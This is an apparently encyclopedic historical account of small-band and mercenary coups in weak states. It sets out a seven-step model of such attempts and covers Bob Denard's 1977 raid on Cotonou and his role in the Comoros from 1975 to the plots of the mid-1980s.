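# Mercenary and small-band coups in weak states

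## What a mercenary coup is and the steps it must complete

A mercenary coup is an attempt by a small group of hired fighters, most of them foreigners, to remove a government by seizing the places and people through which it rules. In May 1978 a few dozen men under the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a group of islands between Mozambique and Madagascar, and overthrew the president. In November 1981 a similar number of men under Mike Hoare, a veteran of the Congo wars of the 1960s, flew into the Seychelles with the same aim but got little further than the airport.

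Small armed groups have repeatedly tried to overthrow governments since 1960, in Africa, the Indian Ocean, the Caribbean and South America. Most failed, at very different stages. Police stopped one group before it reached the country it meant to attack. Another killed a president but had no government to put in his place. Explaining why such small groups sometimes come close but rarely succeed requires a few terms and a way to divide an attempt into steps.

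### Terms

A coup is an illegal, open attempt to remove a government by seizing its centre. "Open" means that the participants have begun to act; until then, it is only a plot. Seizing the centre distinguishes a coup from a rebellion, which has to defeat the government's forces in the field, and from an assassination alone, which leaves the same people in charge of the ministries and barracks.

A mercenary is someone who fights mainly for private pay in a conflict in which his own country has no part, though the legal definition is narrower. Motives are hard to prove, and men accused of being mercenaries tend to deny that they fight for money. Denard detested the word. In a passage from his memoirs quoted in Orbs Patria Nostra's *Colonel Robert Denard*, a biography on the website of his own association, he said he had wanted to serve France and the West against the Eastern bloc. Some attackers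 were not mercenaries by any definition. The men who attacked the Gambian president's residence in 2014, for example, were mostly exiles who wanted their country back. The small band is therefore a more useful unit. It is an attacking group of roughly a dozen to two hundred people, hired or volunteer, who come mostly from outside the state's own forces.

A weak state has few reliable troops or police and little ability to watch its borders. Reliability matters as much as numbers. Haiti had an army of about 5,800 men in 1977, but the data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) quotes a US embassy assessment from that year that judged the regular units "impotent as a fighting force". The dictator François Duvalier had earlier destroyed the army's capacity to organise independently of him. Real strength lay with his private militia and the presidential guard, an armed unit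 that protects the head of state and is separate from the regular army. A ruler who weakens his army in this way is safer from his own generals, but he may also leave few forces to defend the palace against a determined group of outsiders.

A micro-state is a state with a very small population, often an island or a group of islands, though there is no agreed threshold. *Security Problems of Small Island Developing States (SIDS)* (Faizal, 1996) reports that writers measure smallness by population, territory, national income or the strength of the defence forces, often in combination. One scheme it describes awards up to 100 points for national income and up to 50 for the military budget, and 99 states score less than one point. The Comoros had about 400,000 people in 1989, some 30,000 of them in the capital, according to World Bank figures cited in *Le « temps local » des mercenaires (1978-1989)*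 (Bruyere-Ostells). A former Maldivian ambassador to the United Nations said his country had no standing army.

Weak states and micro-states overlap but are not the same. Haiti is a weak state with millions of inhabitants. Luxembourg is tiny, but its NATO membership gives it outside protectors, meaning foreign states able and willing to send force to save or restore a government.

### Officers and outsiders

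A country's own soldiers carry out most coups, and an officer starts with nearly everything he needs. He commands troops who are used to obeying him. They are already armed and in or near the capital, and sentries don't find their presence odd. He has keys or knows who does. He knows the staff, including which colleagues resent the president. After the president is arrested, the officer can keep issuing orders through the same chain of command.

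Outsiders must bring or buy weapons, local knowledge and authority. Their weapons have to cross the border or come from someone inside the country. Their local knowledge has to come from exiles, officials they have paid, or an advance party sent in before the main group. Authority is the hardest to bring, since nobody in the country has any reason to obey them.

Even insiders who capture a ruler can fail to take over his authority. In April 1989, four Haitian officers abducted the country's military ruler, Prosper Avril, as he came home from a party, and drove him to the airport to deport him. According to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, his presidential guard rescued him there, and the attempt collapsed when the general to whom the plotters offered the presidency refused it. The officers failed even though they had rank, troops and custody of Avril. Mercenaries start well behind such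 officers because they have no rank in the country's army.

### What the coup statistics leave out

The best-known data on coups cover insiders almost exclusively. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), counts illegal and overt attempts to unseat the chief executive by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus". An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Civilians in government qualify because they often start coups whose outcome the army then decides. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, for example, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he lacked military support. Foreigners qualify only as helpers, so the data include the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister, which Iranians carried out with help from the CIA, but exclude the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979, because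 the Tanzanian army overthrew him. Powell and Thyne still use this definition and keep the data up to date, most recently adding an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

Of the 14 earlier studies that Powell and Thyne compared, seven defined coups as acts of the armed forces alone, while four used broader definitions that could include civilian groups and even mercenaries. One of those four, by Gregor Ferguson, explicitly mentions mercenaries. Powell and Thyne pooled the events from all 14 studies and excluded 18 as the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. Their codebook labels an attempt by an external force an "invasion".

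The final list holds 457 attempts, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. That success rate is for people who already had troops or offices, so it would be a mistake to apply it to mercenaries arriving from outside. The list includes the 1977 coup in the Seychelles, in which France-Albert René, then prime minister, displaced President James Mancham. Hoare's expedition there four years later, which South African History Online describes as an attempt to restore Mancham, does not fit the definition because it came from outside the state.

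The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* sets a stricter rule, requiring at least one plotter to be a serving member of the military or security forces. If an officer who broke with the government earlier returns with an armed group, the event counts only if serving soldiers helped plan it or carry it out from the start, not if they joined once the attack was under way. This matters for small bands because several of them depended entirely on defection, in which a soldier or official leaves the government's side for the attackers'.

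*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) covers only countries whose population passed 500,000, so it leaves out micro-states such as the Seychelles and the Maldives.

Even when a mercenary attack is in the data, it can be hard to recognise. Marshall's *Coups d’Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* has twelve entries for the Comoros between 1975 and 2000, including plots and allegations, which supports Massey and Baker's description of the country as "coup-prone" in *Comoros*. But the entry for May 1978 names a Comorian politician, Said Atthoumani, as leader and does not mention Denard. The leaders of the 1977 raid on Benin, which Denard commanded, are listed as "unspecified". There is no entry for the violent death in 1989 of the Comorian president, who was killed by one of his own mercenary guards, according to Bruyere-Ostells. The list names "Bob Denard (mercenary)" only for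 1995.

The broadest current register is the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, which lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. It classifies events by who began them, rebels as well as soldiers, and has restored 66 events that Powell and Thyne excluded, so it is more useful for finding attempts by outsiders. Still, nobody has a reliable count of small-band attempts, so they have to be studied mainly through individual cases.

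### The seven steps

The cases are easier to compare when each attempt is broken into the same seven steps.

1. Sponsor and money. A sponsor (the government, exile group or investor that pays for an attempt or shelters it) must keep the group together until it sets out; failure looks like unpaid men drifting home, or a backer who withdraws.
2. Secrecy. The target government and its friends must not learn of the plan in time to act; failure looks like police waiting for an aircraft.
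3. Entry. Men and weapons must both get into the country; in the Seychelles, South African History Online recounts, failure took the form of a customs inspector finding a gun in a traveller's luggage.
4. Seizure of key places. The attackers must take control of the centre of government, which usually includes the head of government in person; failure looks like a president who gets away and is still able to telephone for help.
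5. Obedience. Soldiers, police and officials must follow the new orders, or at least stay out of the fight; failure looks like a band that holds a building and nothing else.
6. Holding power. The new rulers must still be governing after the surprise has worn off, with salaries paid and rivals contained; failure looks like a counter-attack, or a falling-out among the winners.
7. Acceptance abroad. Foreign states must deal with the new government or at any rate leave it alone; failure looks like an outside protector's troops landing to reverse the result.

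An army coup normally starts at the fourth step, because officers have no border to cross and no fighters to hire. A small band has to complete all seven steps, and failure at any one can end the attempt. A plan can therefore look sound at every step and still be likely to fail. For example, if a band had a four-in-five chance at each step and the steps were independent, its chance of completing them all would be about one in five. In practice the steps are not independent. A government that sponsors an attack may also be able to shield the outcome from foreign pressure, and a leak at the second step can ruin every later one.

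The sixth step has no natural end, so whether a coup counts as a success can depend on how long the plotters are required to hold power. Powell and Thyne require seven days, and Marshall and Marshall require a month. Denard's return to the Comoros in 1995 was close to the seven-day threshold. Grey Dynamics' *Bob Denard*, a profile by a private intelligence firm, reports that he was in control for a week before his arrest, but Marshall, who also requires a week, records the attempt as a failure. Failure seems the fairer description, since French troops ended the coup.

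### The main cases

Force sizes are approximate, and accounts disagree even about the most famous attack, in the Comoros in 1978. Bruyere-Ostells, a historian who has worked in Denard's private papers, gives a team of 22 mercenaries. The Orbs Patria Nostra biography gives 46 volunteers and four sailors, which is closer to the figure of fifty found elsewhere, and puts the 1977 force at 90. ROAPE, the website of the *Review of African Political Economy*, counts 45 men with Hoare in the Seychelles. In the Maldives, about eighty fighters landed by speedboat, and *Mercenary Coup Attempt in Maldives 1988* adds that a similar number had already entered the capital disguised as visitors.

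The 1989 Comoros case is the exception, because the mercenaries were already officers in the presidential guard and did not need to break in. The ten cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Attempts that collapsed early and quietly left little trace, so the known cases are skewed toward those that got far enough to make news.

| Date | Place | Approximate size of force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
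| 16 January 1977 | Cotonou, Benin | 90 | Failed; attackers withdrew |
| 13 May 1978 | Comoros | 22 to 50 | Succeeded |
| 25 November 1981 | Seychelles | 45 | Failed at the airport |
| 3 November 1988 | Malé, Maldives | 80 landed, about as many already there | Failed; Indian troops intervened |
| 26–27 November 1989 | Comoros | 30 Europeans in a guard of 700 | President killed; mercenaries left after French intervention |
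| 27–28 September 1995 | Comoros | About 30 | Held power about a week; French troops intervened |
| 7 March 2004 | Equatorial Guinea | About 70, plus an advance party | Failed before arrival |
| 30 December 2014 | Banjul, The Gambia | About a dozen | Failed at the president's residence |
| 3–4 May 2020 | Venezuela | About 60 | Failed on the coast |
| 7 July 2021 | Port-au-Prince, Haiti | More than two dozen | President killed; no seizure of power |

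## Sponsors, pay and recruits: from Katanga to the 1977 raid on Cotonou

A small band can rarely finance itself, so a sponsor has to arm the men, pay them for months and give them somewhere to train. In Cold War Africa the sponsor was often a government that did not want to send its own army.

Governments used mercenaries mainly because a government could deny any link to them, whereas it had to answer for its own soldiers. Alain Leluc, a journalist who knew Bob Denard, wrote in the French magazine *Historia* that mercenaries "can be disavowed or dropped at will". Benin's chargé d'affaires, Houngavou (1980), circulated Leluc's profile at the United Nations, along with an article by Véronique Vucher-Bondet on Denard's 1977 raid on Cotonou, Benin's main city. Both pieces are magazine journalism, and Leluc plainly likes his subject.

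Hired men were also cheap. The Cotonou raid had a budget of about $1 million, not counting arms and food. Recruits were easy to find because France's wars in Indochina, which ended in 1954, and Algeria, which ended in 1962, had left many trained men without much of a career.

Besides money, a sponsor can supply weapons, a base, aircraft, travel papers for the men, and a promise to recognise the government they install. Until the men set out, the sponsor can take nearly all of this back by closing the base or stopping the pay. Once they have landed, it has little control over them, though it can still refuse to rescue or acknowledge them.

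### Katanga, 1960 to 1963

The post-colonial trade in mercenaries began in Katanga, the mining province in the south of the former Belgian Congo. On 11 July 1960, eleven days after the Congo became independent, the provincial leader Moïse Tshombe declared Katanga a separate state. The UN sent troops to the Congo, and they later fought his forces. Tshombe had hardly any army of his own, so he hired mercenaries with the taxes that the Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, the Belgian company that mined the province's copper, paid to him rather than to the central government.

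Barnay (2014), in *Aux frontières du mercenariat*, a thesis on the French fighters in Katanga, cites a Belgian officer's estimate of nearly 650 foreigners in Tshombe's forces at the end of 1961. At most about thirty were French, but their importance was out of proportion to their number. Brian Urquhart, a UN official who dealt with the crisis, dismissed the ordinary mercenaries as "a bunch of clapped-out Belgians, South Africans and so on". He considered the French far more dangerous because they were professional officers who had fought in Indochina and Algeria.

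France let these men go to Katanga but did not pay them; their wages came from taxes paid by a Belgian mining company. Barnay writes that Pierre Messmer, the armies minister, tacitly approved the release of soldiers who had come back from Algeria. The government feared that they might otherwise join the OAS, the underground organisation fighting to keep Algeria French. Their departure removed potential rebels from France and, in Barnay's view, gave it an indirect way to keep some influence in central Africa.

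Denard lacked the standing of the French officers. He had been a naval gunner in Indochina and then a policeman in Morocco, where he spent 14 months in prison over a plot to kill the French prime minister Pierre Mendès-France before a court acquitted him. He was selling and repairing cookers when he read a newspaper article about Katanga. Leluc reports that he became a second lieutenant there by mistake, because the major who enrolled him took *officier marinier*, the French navy's term for a petty officer, to mean an officer. Denard later promoted himself to captain. Mike Hoare, a former British army officer who had settled in South Africa, also first worked as a mercenary in Katanga, where he led a unit of English speakers.

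Tshombe could not always protect the men he hired. Under UN pressure he dismissed his Europeans in August 1961, but Denard was back by 10 September. When the secession collapsed in the winter of 1962–63, Denard and others crossed into Angola, where the Portuguese disarmed them.

### The Simba rebellion and the revolt of 1967

In 1964 many of the same men went back to the Congo to fight for the central government. Tshombe had returned from exile as prime minister of the whole country, and rebels known as Simbas held much of the east. Tshombe commissioned Hoare to raise 5 Commando, a few hundred English speakers, many of them South African. French speakers served mainly in 6 Commando. The United States provided air support and Belgium provided officers. In November, Belgian paratroopers jumped from American aircraft over Stanleyville (now Kisangani) to free hostages, while a column with Hoare's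 men in the lead approached by road. Mercenaries did much of the ground fighting, so the United States and Belgium did not have to commit troops to a long campaign.

The campaign made the mercenaries' reputation, but it is weak evidence for what a small band can do alone. Denard, who had spent part of the interval training royalist fighters in Yemen, commanded 90 Europeans and 3,000 African soldiers, by Leluc's count. The Europeans served as officers and shock troops in a government army that had air support.

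Hoare left the Congo at the end of 1965. Denard stayed and went to work for Joseph Mobutu, the army commander, who had seized power that November. Some of Denard's old comrades called this a betrayal of Tshombe. "I was not involved in politics," he told Leluc. Mobutu made him a lieutenant-colonel, and Denard stood by him when Katangese soldiers mutinied in July 1966.

By 1967 Mobutu wanted to get rid of the mercenaries, who embarrassed him in front of other African governments. When he moved to disarm the men of Jean Schramme, a Belgian planter turned commander, Denard expected to be next and joined Schramme in a revolt in July. A ricocheting bullet soon hit Denard in the back of the neck, and he left for hospital in Rhodesia.

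Schramme fought his way to Bukavu, a town on the Rwandan border, with a little over a hundred Europeans and several hundred Katangese. They captured it in August and held it against the Congolese army for nearly three months. Denard tried to relieve them from Angola, an effort Leluc calls "a total fiasco". Schramme never forgave Denard for promising help he could not deliver. In early November the defenders crossed into Rwanda and gave up their weapons.

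A ruler who can dismiss his mercenaries at will gives them a reason to turn on him first, and a mercenary unit inside the country is hard to dismiss safely. But after the revolt Schramme had no state to resupply or recognise him, so holding Bukavu only postponed his defeat.

### Preparing the Cotonou raid

Benin, called Dahomey until 1975, was a poor West African state whose president, Mathieu Kérékou, had taken power in 1972 and adopted Marxism-Leninism. The raid against him is unusually well documented because Denard left his files at the airport. The main source is the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Special Mission* (1977). Diplomats from India, Libya and Panama spent nine days in Cotonou a month after the attack, questioning witnesses and examining the files. Their inquiry was not entirely neutral, since Libya had co-sponsored the resolution that sent them, and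 Benin's government supplied the documents and the only prisoner.

The papers included an unsigned contract dated 5 November 1976 between an exile group, the Front for the Liberation and Rehabilitation of Dahomey, and "Gilbert Bourgeaud", one of Denard's aliases. It engaged him to find 90 men, two-thirds of them European and the rest African. The planners wanted the Africans for the purpose of "Africanizing" the force. The group's leader, Gratien Pognon, a former ambassador, was to become president. Denard would receive $475,000 before the operation and $530,000 after it. Another budget puts the later payment at $575,000. That budget covers air tickets and three months' guaranteed wages, and leaves arms, equipment and food to "the employer on the spot".

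Denard found most of the Europeans through newspaper advertisements for an overseas security company. Leluc says that 4,000 men replied and that Denard took about 50, adding a dozen or so veterans of his earlier campaigns. Ordinary recruits were to get about $1,500 a month. A captured chart of 80 names lists service in Algeria, Indochina, the Congo and Yemen for many of the men, but Leluc writes that many of the new recruits had never been under fire. Experienced men were becoming scarce because the colonial wars had ended years earlier.

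Some of the Africans were not mercenaries in the ordinary sense. Ba Alpha Oumarou, the prisoner, was a Guinean living in Senegal who had volunteered for what he thought was a movement against Guinea's president, Sékou Touré. The recruiter told him to expect no salary. He flew from Dakar to Casablanca on 30 December under a false name, passed through the airport without the usual checks, and trained for about ten days at a base near Marrakesh. He learned that he was going to Benin only on 14 January, the day before departure. Some of the Beninese in the force were former soldiers with their own grievances. One of them, Marc Soglo, had taken part in a failed coup in 1973 and later escaped from prison.

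### Sunday, 16 January 1977

The force left Morocco by jet on the afternoon of 15 January and reached Franceville, in Gabon, at about 9 p.m. There the men loaded their equipment onto an unmarked DC-7 propeller aircraft. Engine trouble delayed takeoff by roughly two hours, until about 1 a.m. Ba recalled that someone handed out white pills to keep the men awake.

The delay mattered because the planners had wanted to land at 6 a.m., when the control tower at Cotonou would have been empty. On Sundays its controllers started at 6.30. The planners had also noted that the attackers could take cars from the airport and reach the palace and the main army camp in five minutes.

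A meteorologist starting his shift at 7.03 a.m. saw the aircraft land without permission or runway lights. Armed men slid down ropes, fired into the air and took the control tower. A Beninese sergeant, Jean-Baptiste Favi, tried to telephone his commander, then locked the telephone and pocketed the key before he surrendered. According to Vucher-Bondet, the call got through and alerted the palace guard. The crews of two small armoured cars tried to resist, but the attackers destroyed one car and the other's gun jammed.

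**7.10 to 8 a.m.** The attackers split into three columns. One followed the beach towards the palace, another took the central avenue to an apartment block about 200 metres from the palace, and the third made for Camp Guezo, the main army camp. They took some cars, but many walked. At 7.45 the representative of the European Economic Community watched 30 to 40 men go by on foot, only 800 metres from the airport. Residents noticed how relaxed and sunburnt they looked.

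**8 to 9.30 a.m.** The attackers fired machine guns at the palace from a fourth-floor flat in the apartment block, and their mortars hit the palace repeatedly. Two shells went through the ceiling of President Kérékou's bedroom, but he was not in the palace. The government still held the radio station, which the planners had listed as a target, and was using it to call on citizens to go to the airport and fight. The officer in charge of palace security told the UN Security Council mission that about 40 men had attacked the palace and that the shooting had lasted about two hours. The attackers got little closer than the Congress Hall, across a large open square.

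**9.30 to about 10.30 a.m.** The attackers withdrew when reinforcements arrived from Camp Guezo. At 9.50 a diplomat saw two squads of about 20 men heading back to the airport in single file. Vucher-Bondet describes a disorderly retreat in which men had forgotten their radio frequencies and did not know what the other groups were doing. Pognon, who had waited at the airport with the speech he would give as president, told the American pilot to take off, and the pilot punched him. Denard had parked a jeep in front of the plane's wheels, so it could not have left. Most witnesses say the plane took off between 10 and 10.30.

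Six Beninese died, five of them soldiers, and 51 people were wounded. The mission saw the bodies of two attackers. Estimates of the attackers' total losses range from two dead, according to Vucher-Bondet, to about ten, according to the palace security officer. The mission also listed one civilian as missing. He may have been Sylvain Comlan, a resident who Vucher-Bondet says surrendered to the mercenaries and left with them on the aircraft.

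Benin's army had about 600 men in the city, against roughly a hundred attackers. The raiders could still have won if they had caught Kérékou, or if the garrison had stayed in barracks. Guinea's representative read out a letter at the UN claiming that Denard had received assurances of help from inside Benin's government and army. The mission recorded no sign of any unit changing sides.

In the rush to leave, the attackers abandoned mortars, heavy machine guns and a munitions case marked "Colonel Maurin", another of Denard's aliases. The case held the operation orders, the contract, the budget, lists of personnel, identity papers and a proclamation for the new government to broadcast. They also left Ba behind, who had stayed at his post on the airport roof until he saw the aircraft take off.

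### The evidence against the sponsors

The evidence is strongest for Morocco and Gabon. Ba described a Moroccan base guarded by Moroccan gendarmes, and one operation order was headed "Base de Benguerir", the name of an air base near Marrakesh. He said the men had orders to throw away their Moroccan cigarettes before leaving, and the UN Security Council mission found some of that brand among the things left in Cotonou. The force had changed aircraft in Gabon, and the case contained a decision signed by Gabon's president, Omar Bongo, hiring "Bourgeaud" as his adviser from August 1976 at 500,000 CFA francs a month, along with a matching pay slip for November.

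The governments answered in April. At the UN Security Council's *2000th Meeting* (1977), Gabon's representative asked why professionals would carry pay slips and family photographs into battle, called the affair a clumsily staged scenario, and invited the mission to continue its inquiry in Gabon. At the UN Security Council's *2001st Meeting* (1977), Morocco's representative attacked the reliance on one dubious witness. Both pointed out that Benin had first spoken of "quite a number of mercenaries" left behind but had produced only one. Senegal's representative said that his country had no part in the affair and that its immigration police could not identify Ba.

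These were fair objections. Benin had held Ba for a month before the mission met him, and the mission said it had been unable to verify his account or the documents on these points. Its chairman did tell the Council that long questioning had revealed no contradictions and that Ba's story matched the documents.

Forgery is still unlikely. Benin's representative told the Council that Bourgeaud was a French lieutenant-colonel, so his government evidently did not realise that it had the papers of the best-known French mercenary in Africa, whereas a forger would have known whom he was framing. Vucher-Bondet also tells the story of the forgotten case from the mercenaries' side, and describes Denard searching the aircraft for it after take-off. Her article draws heavily on the published documents, but the scenes on board cannot have come from them.

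The document implicating Togo was less direct. It is a coded order describing a meeting on 2 January 1977 at which the heads of state of "Moana" and "Zangaro" agreed on preventive action against "Banalia". (Zangaro is the invented African country in Frederick Forsyth's mercenary novel *The Dogs of War*.) According to the order, Zangaro borders Banalia and Moana borders neither. Vucher-Bondet takes Zangaro to be Togo, Banalia to be Benin and Moana to be Gabon, which fits this geography, and adds that the leaders of Togo, Gabon and Morocco were to fund the raid through the exile front. Jacques Foccart, who had run French policy in Africa under de Gaulle, later denied knowing of the plan but acknowledged that the leaders of Togo, Gabon, Morocco and Ivory Coast had backed it. Because he was so close to those governments, his acknowledgement is probably stronger evidence than the code names.

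France's role is harder to establish. Benin's representative blamed "reactionary neo-colonialist circles in France", citing the men's nationality, their air tickets from Paris and their funding, but insisted that France itself remained a friend. The French representative replied at the UN Security Council that no French service had taken part and that the army had no officer matching Bourgeaud's description. The second statement was probably true, but it proved little, because Bourgeaud was an alias of Denard, who had left the navy as a petty officer. The day before, Guinea's representative had come much closer to identifying him, naming the commander as "Colonel Bob Donare".

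The papers that the mission listed include no order from a French official. Some historians implicate René Journiac, the French president's adviser on Africa, and French intelligence is unlikely to have missed the recruitment of some 60 Europeans, most of them French, through newspaper advertisements. French officials therefore probably knew of the plan, but there is no proof that anyone in Paris directed the raid.

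### Adventurers or instruments

It suited French officials to describe the raiders as "hot-headed adventurers", as their representative did, just as it suited Benin to call them tools of imperialism. But the French description doesn't explain how the raiders trained for weeks on a guarded Moroccan airfield and changed aircraft at night in Gabon with a load of mortars. They would have needed permission from people in authority.

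Calling the mercenaries instruments of states overstates their obedience. Denard had served Tshombe and then Mobutu before taking up arms against Mobutu, and he had his own plans at Cotonou. Leluc says that his unit was to stay on as the new president's guard and become a permanent force for hire to friendly governments. While the sponsors wanted Kérékou gone, Denard wanted a lasting position under his successor. He is better understood as a contractor who depended on states to reach the target but was largely his own master once there.

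The arrangement protected the sponsors even though he left much of the evidence behind. Benin put its losses at 6 billion CFA francs, about $24 million at the time and more than twenty times the raid's budget. The UN Security Council condemned the attack in April 1977. In November, its *resolution 419* (1977) repeated the condemnation and called on states to cooperate in collecting more information about the mercenaries. Neither resolution named a government as sponsor.

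The failure hurt Denard more. Many of his men left him, and according to Leluc his sponsors no longer trusted him. He funded his next expedition, to the Comoros, with his own savings and money from an exiled politician and his partners.

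## Seizing and holding a state: Bob Denard in the Comoros, 1975 to 1995

Ahmed Abdallah, the exiled first president of the Comoros, helped to pay for Denard's next expedition. Denard had helped to depose him in 1975. Denard restored Abdallah to power in 1978, still controlled the presidential guard when Abdallah died violently in 1989, and returned in 1995 to overthrow Abdallah's successor. For eleven of those years, Denard and a few dozen Europeans led the strongest armed force in the country. No other mercenary leader of the period held a state for nearly as long.

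### 1975: finishing someone else's coup

Abdallah declared the Comoros independent of France on 6 July 1975. Three of the four islands joined the new state, while Mayotte stayed French. On 3 August his opponents took power in Moroni, the capital, and Ali Soilih soon became their leader. Abdallah still held the neighbouring island of Anjouan.

Soilih's side offered Denard a $15,000 advance to help raise an army, according to The National Interest's *Meet Bob Denard*. He called in old associates from France and Gabon, bought ten tons of weapons and supplies, and took a commercial flight to Moroni. There he handed unloaded weapons to young Comorians and sent them racing across the island as a show of force. He and his men then flew to Anjouan and besieged Abdallah in his villa until he surrendered. The only person killed was a young relative of Soilih's, whom a guard attacked with a machete.

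According to the biography published by Orbs Patria Nostra, Denard's own association, he consolidated a coup that had already taken place, retaking the two outer islands and training a militia. This is more believable than the accounts that credit him with the whole coup, since the association had no reason to understate his role. Denard's employers already held the capital, so he could arrive as an ordinary airline passenger. He left after falling out with Soilih over ideology, but by then he knew the islands and many of the influential people there.

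### The landing of May 1978

Soilih governed as a revolutionary. He restricted religious practice and traditional weddings in a devoutly Muslim country, had the government archives destroyed and drew closer to China. France withdrew its aid and civil servants, and living standards fell. By 1978 he had few supporters left outside his militia.

Abdallah, in exile in Paris, and his former vice-president, Mohamed Ahmed, financed the attempt to remove Ali Soilih. They were much weaker sponsors than the governments behind the Cotonou raid, with no airfield or armoury to lend. The Orbs Patria Nostra biography says that expected support from Oman and South Africa fell through. The journalist Philippe Chapleau examined Denard's private trunks in the early 1990s. His chapter on Denard in the conference volume *Armées privées, armées d'État*, edited by Romer and Henninger, says that Denard's men carried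 hunting guns because Denard struggled to find military weapons. One of the men admitted a few hours before the landing that he had no military experience.

The plan stayed secret from the Comorian government, but the French authorities knew of it. The men sailed from Lorient, in Brittany, on a trawler called the *Antinéa*, and went round the Cape of Good Hope. They spent 33 days at sea, 27 of them without a stop. Denard always maintained that the SDECE, France's foreign intelligence service, had covered the operation in liaison with René Journiac at the president's office, and that President Giscard d'Estaing heard of the landing the same morning. Bruyere-Ostells accepts that the French authorities knew of the plan, and cites Michel Roussin, then chief of staff to the head of the SDECE, who later told a court that the service had covered it. His testimony could help the defendants, but it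 also reflected poorly on his old service.

The whole group landed with its weapons at Itsandra beach, just north of Moroni, on the night of 12–13 May. Bruyere-Ostells puts their number at 22, another estimate is 43, and *Mercenary Coup in Comoros 1978*, an entry in an online database of conflicts, gives 50 and adds that most were former French paratroopers. The higher figures are more likely, because Denard's admirers also arrived at 50, even though a smaller force would have made a better story. The 22 may have been a core group, or the men who stayed on afterwards.

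Seizing the centre took one night. The attackers overcame the militia, captured Soilih and released his political prisoners. About five people died.

Comorians obeyed the new rulers almost at once. The regular army did not resist, and according to the conflict database, most of the population welcomed the coup. A garrison willing to fight, like the one in Cotonou, would have outnumbered Denard's men, who were armed with shotguns, so the landing's success owed much to Soilih's isolation.

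To hold power, the attackers needed a Comorian government. Said Atthoumani, who had been a minister under Abdallah, led a provisional government for a few days. Abdallah and Ahmed then flew in as joint presidents and on 24 May proclaimed a Federal Islamic Republic, which Abdallah soon headed alone. Soilih died on 29 May. The new government said he had been shot while trying to escape from house arrest, but few people believed this. Whoever ordered it, his death removed the obvious figurehead for a counter-coup.

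Acceptance abroad took longest. Madagascar, the Seychelles, Libya and Mozambique all issued hostile statements in the first weeks, and the Organisation of African Unity wanted the mercenaries out. Denard left for Paris on 26 September, on French orders and under pressure from the organisation, according to his biography, but most of what he had built remained. Other governments were able to deal with the former president who was back in office, and relations with the neighbours soon became normal. France resumed military cooperation after a three-year break and, before the year was out, signed defence agreements with the Comoros that later served as the grounds for removing Denard.

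### From a landing party to a presidential guard

In the Comoros, Denard turned his raiders into the president's guard, as he had hoped to do at Cotonou. The idea had French origins. Bat (2019), in *Bob Denard's presidential guard*, traces it to the guard formed in Gabon after an attempted coup there in 1964. Abdallah had already been overthrown once by armed men, and he preferred to keep the men who had returned him to power.

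Sources disagree on the guard's size. Bruyere-Ostells cites a document from Denard's papers that gives 200 Comorians and 20 "foreign technicians" at its creation in 1979. Chapleau gives 109 men for the same year. Both figures may be right, because South Africa agreed late in 1979 to equip and pay for a second company. By 1989 the guard had about 700 men, including some 30 European officers, according to Bruyere-Ostells. CDEF's *Répertoire typologique des opérations* (2005), an official French army record of French operations in Africa, gives 600 men for the guard and 500 for the regular army in one passage, but reverses the figures in another.

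The guard's quality mattered more than its exact size. CDEF rates the regular army as poorly equipped and of little fighting value, and the guard as well trained and well armed. The guard held the airports, the capital, the government buildings and the coast road on the main island. It also watched the landing beaches, which made it much harder for anyone else to repeat the 1978 landing.

A decree gave the Europeans the status of "officers serving as foreigners". Foreign officers commanded local soldiers, the reverse of the arrangement in the French Foreign Legion. The first officers were French and Belgian veterans of the African wars, while later recruits were often students or reserve officers from France. Roger Ghys, rather than Denard, held the formal command for most of the period, from 1979 to 1987. Ghys, a Belgian known in the islands as Commandant Charles, had learned of the 1978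 coup from television and then got back in touch with Denard, his former chief.

### Who paid, and what they got

The Comorian treasury could not pay for such a unit, so Denard turned to South Africa. The first cheque, for three months' wages, arrived on 24 November 1979. Denard told a researcher that the subsidy averaged about a billion CFA francs a year (some €4.8 million in today's money). Three-quarters came from the defence ministry, mainly from secret service funds, and the rest from the foreign ministry.

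South Africa had been under a mandatory UN arms embargo since 1977 and was fighting or undermining several of its neighbours. In return for its money, it got three services that it could not easily buy elsewhere. About ten of its signals specialists set up a listening station on the main island in 1981 and passed what they heard from Mozambique and Angola to Pretoria. Its arms buyers travelled on Comorian passports, several of which Chapleau later found in Denard's trunks. Weapons for anti-communist rebels in Angola and Mozambique passed through Moroni, and the guard sometimes handled the last stage of delivery. In 1984 the guard re-equipped with Chinese arms that South African agents had bought for the Angolan rebels.

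France mostly gave permission, with some practical help. It trained members of the guard in intelligence and police work, and its own services received some of the intelligence from the listening station, according to Denard. The islands lay on the oil tankers' route through the Mozambique Channel, where France had lost its large base in Madagascar in 1973. A friendly government in Moroni was useful to France and cost it very little, because France did not employ the men who kept that government in power.

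French tolerance of Denard had limits, however. In 1981 he sent a small team from the guard to Chad to help the rebel leader Hissène Habré, and France forced it to withdraw. South Africa also considered Denard for the operation against the Seychelles that Mike Hoare eventually led, at a time when France's relations with the Seychelles government were improving. French officials began to consider replacing Denard with one of his lieutenants, whom they hoped to control more easily. In 1988 the guard dismissed two officers suspected of working to remove Denard.

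The guard also went into business. It lent its equipment to public works and ran a model farm, and South African capital paid for two hotels. When the South African subsidy shrank in the late 1980s, Denard set up a company called Sogecom, which hired out the guard's lorries for construction and its soldiers as hotel watchmen. He also planned to overthrow the government of Vanuatu, in the Pacific, with money from businessmen in Australia and New Caledonia, and officers of the guard had already scouted the islands. He wanted the Comoros as a permanent base from which to sell military services.

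Abdallah remained the lawful head of state throughout, and he was more than a puppet, with his own following and his own dealings with Paris. Protected by the guard, he closed down political competition. From 1982 only his party could operate legally, and in 1984 he was the only candidate for president. Because his opponents had no legal way to remove him, they turned to the soldiers.

### The plots of 1985 and 1987

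The first serious plot came from inside the guard. In March 1985 its officers uncovered a plan by Comorian privates and sergeants to overthrow their European commanders. The plotters were in touch with socialist opponents of the regime. The guard had kept the regular army in check, but its Comorian members outnumbered the Europeans by more than ten to one.

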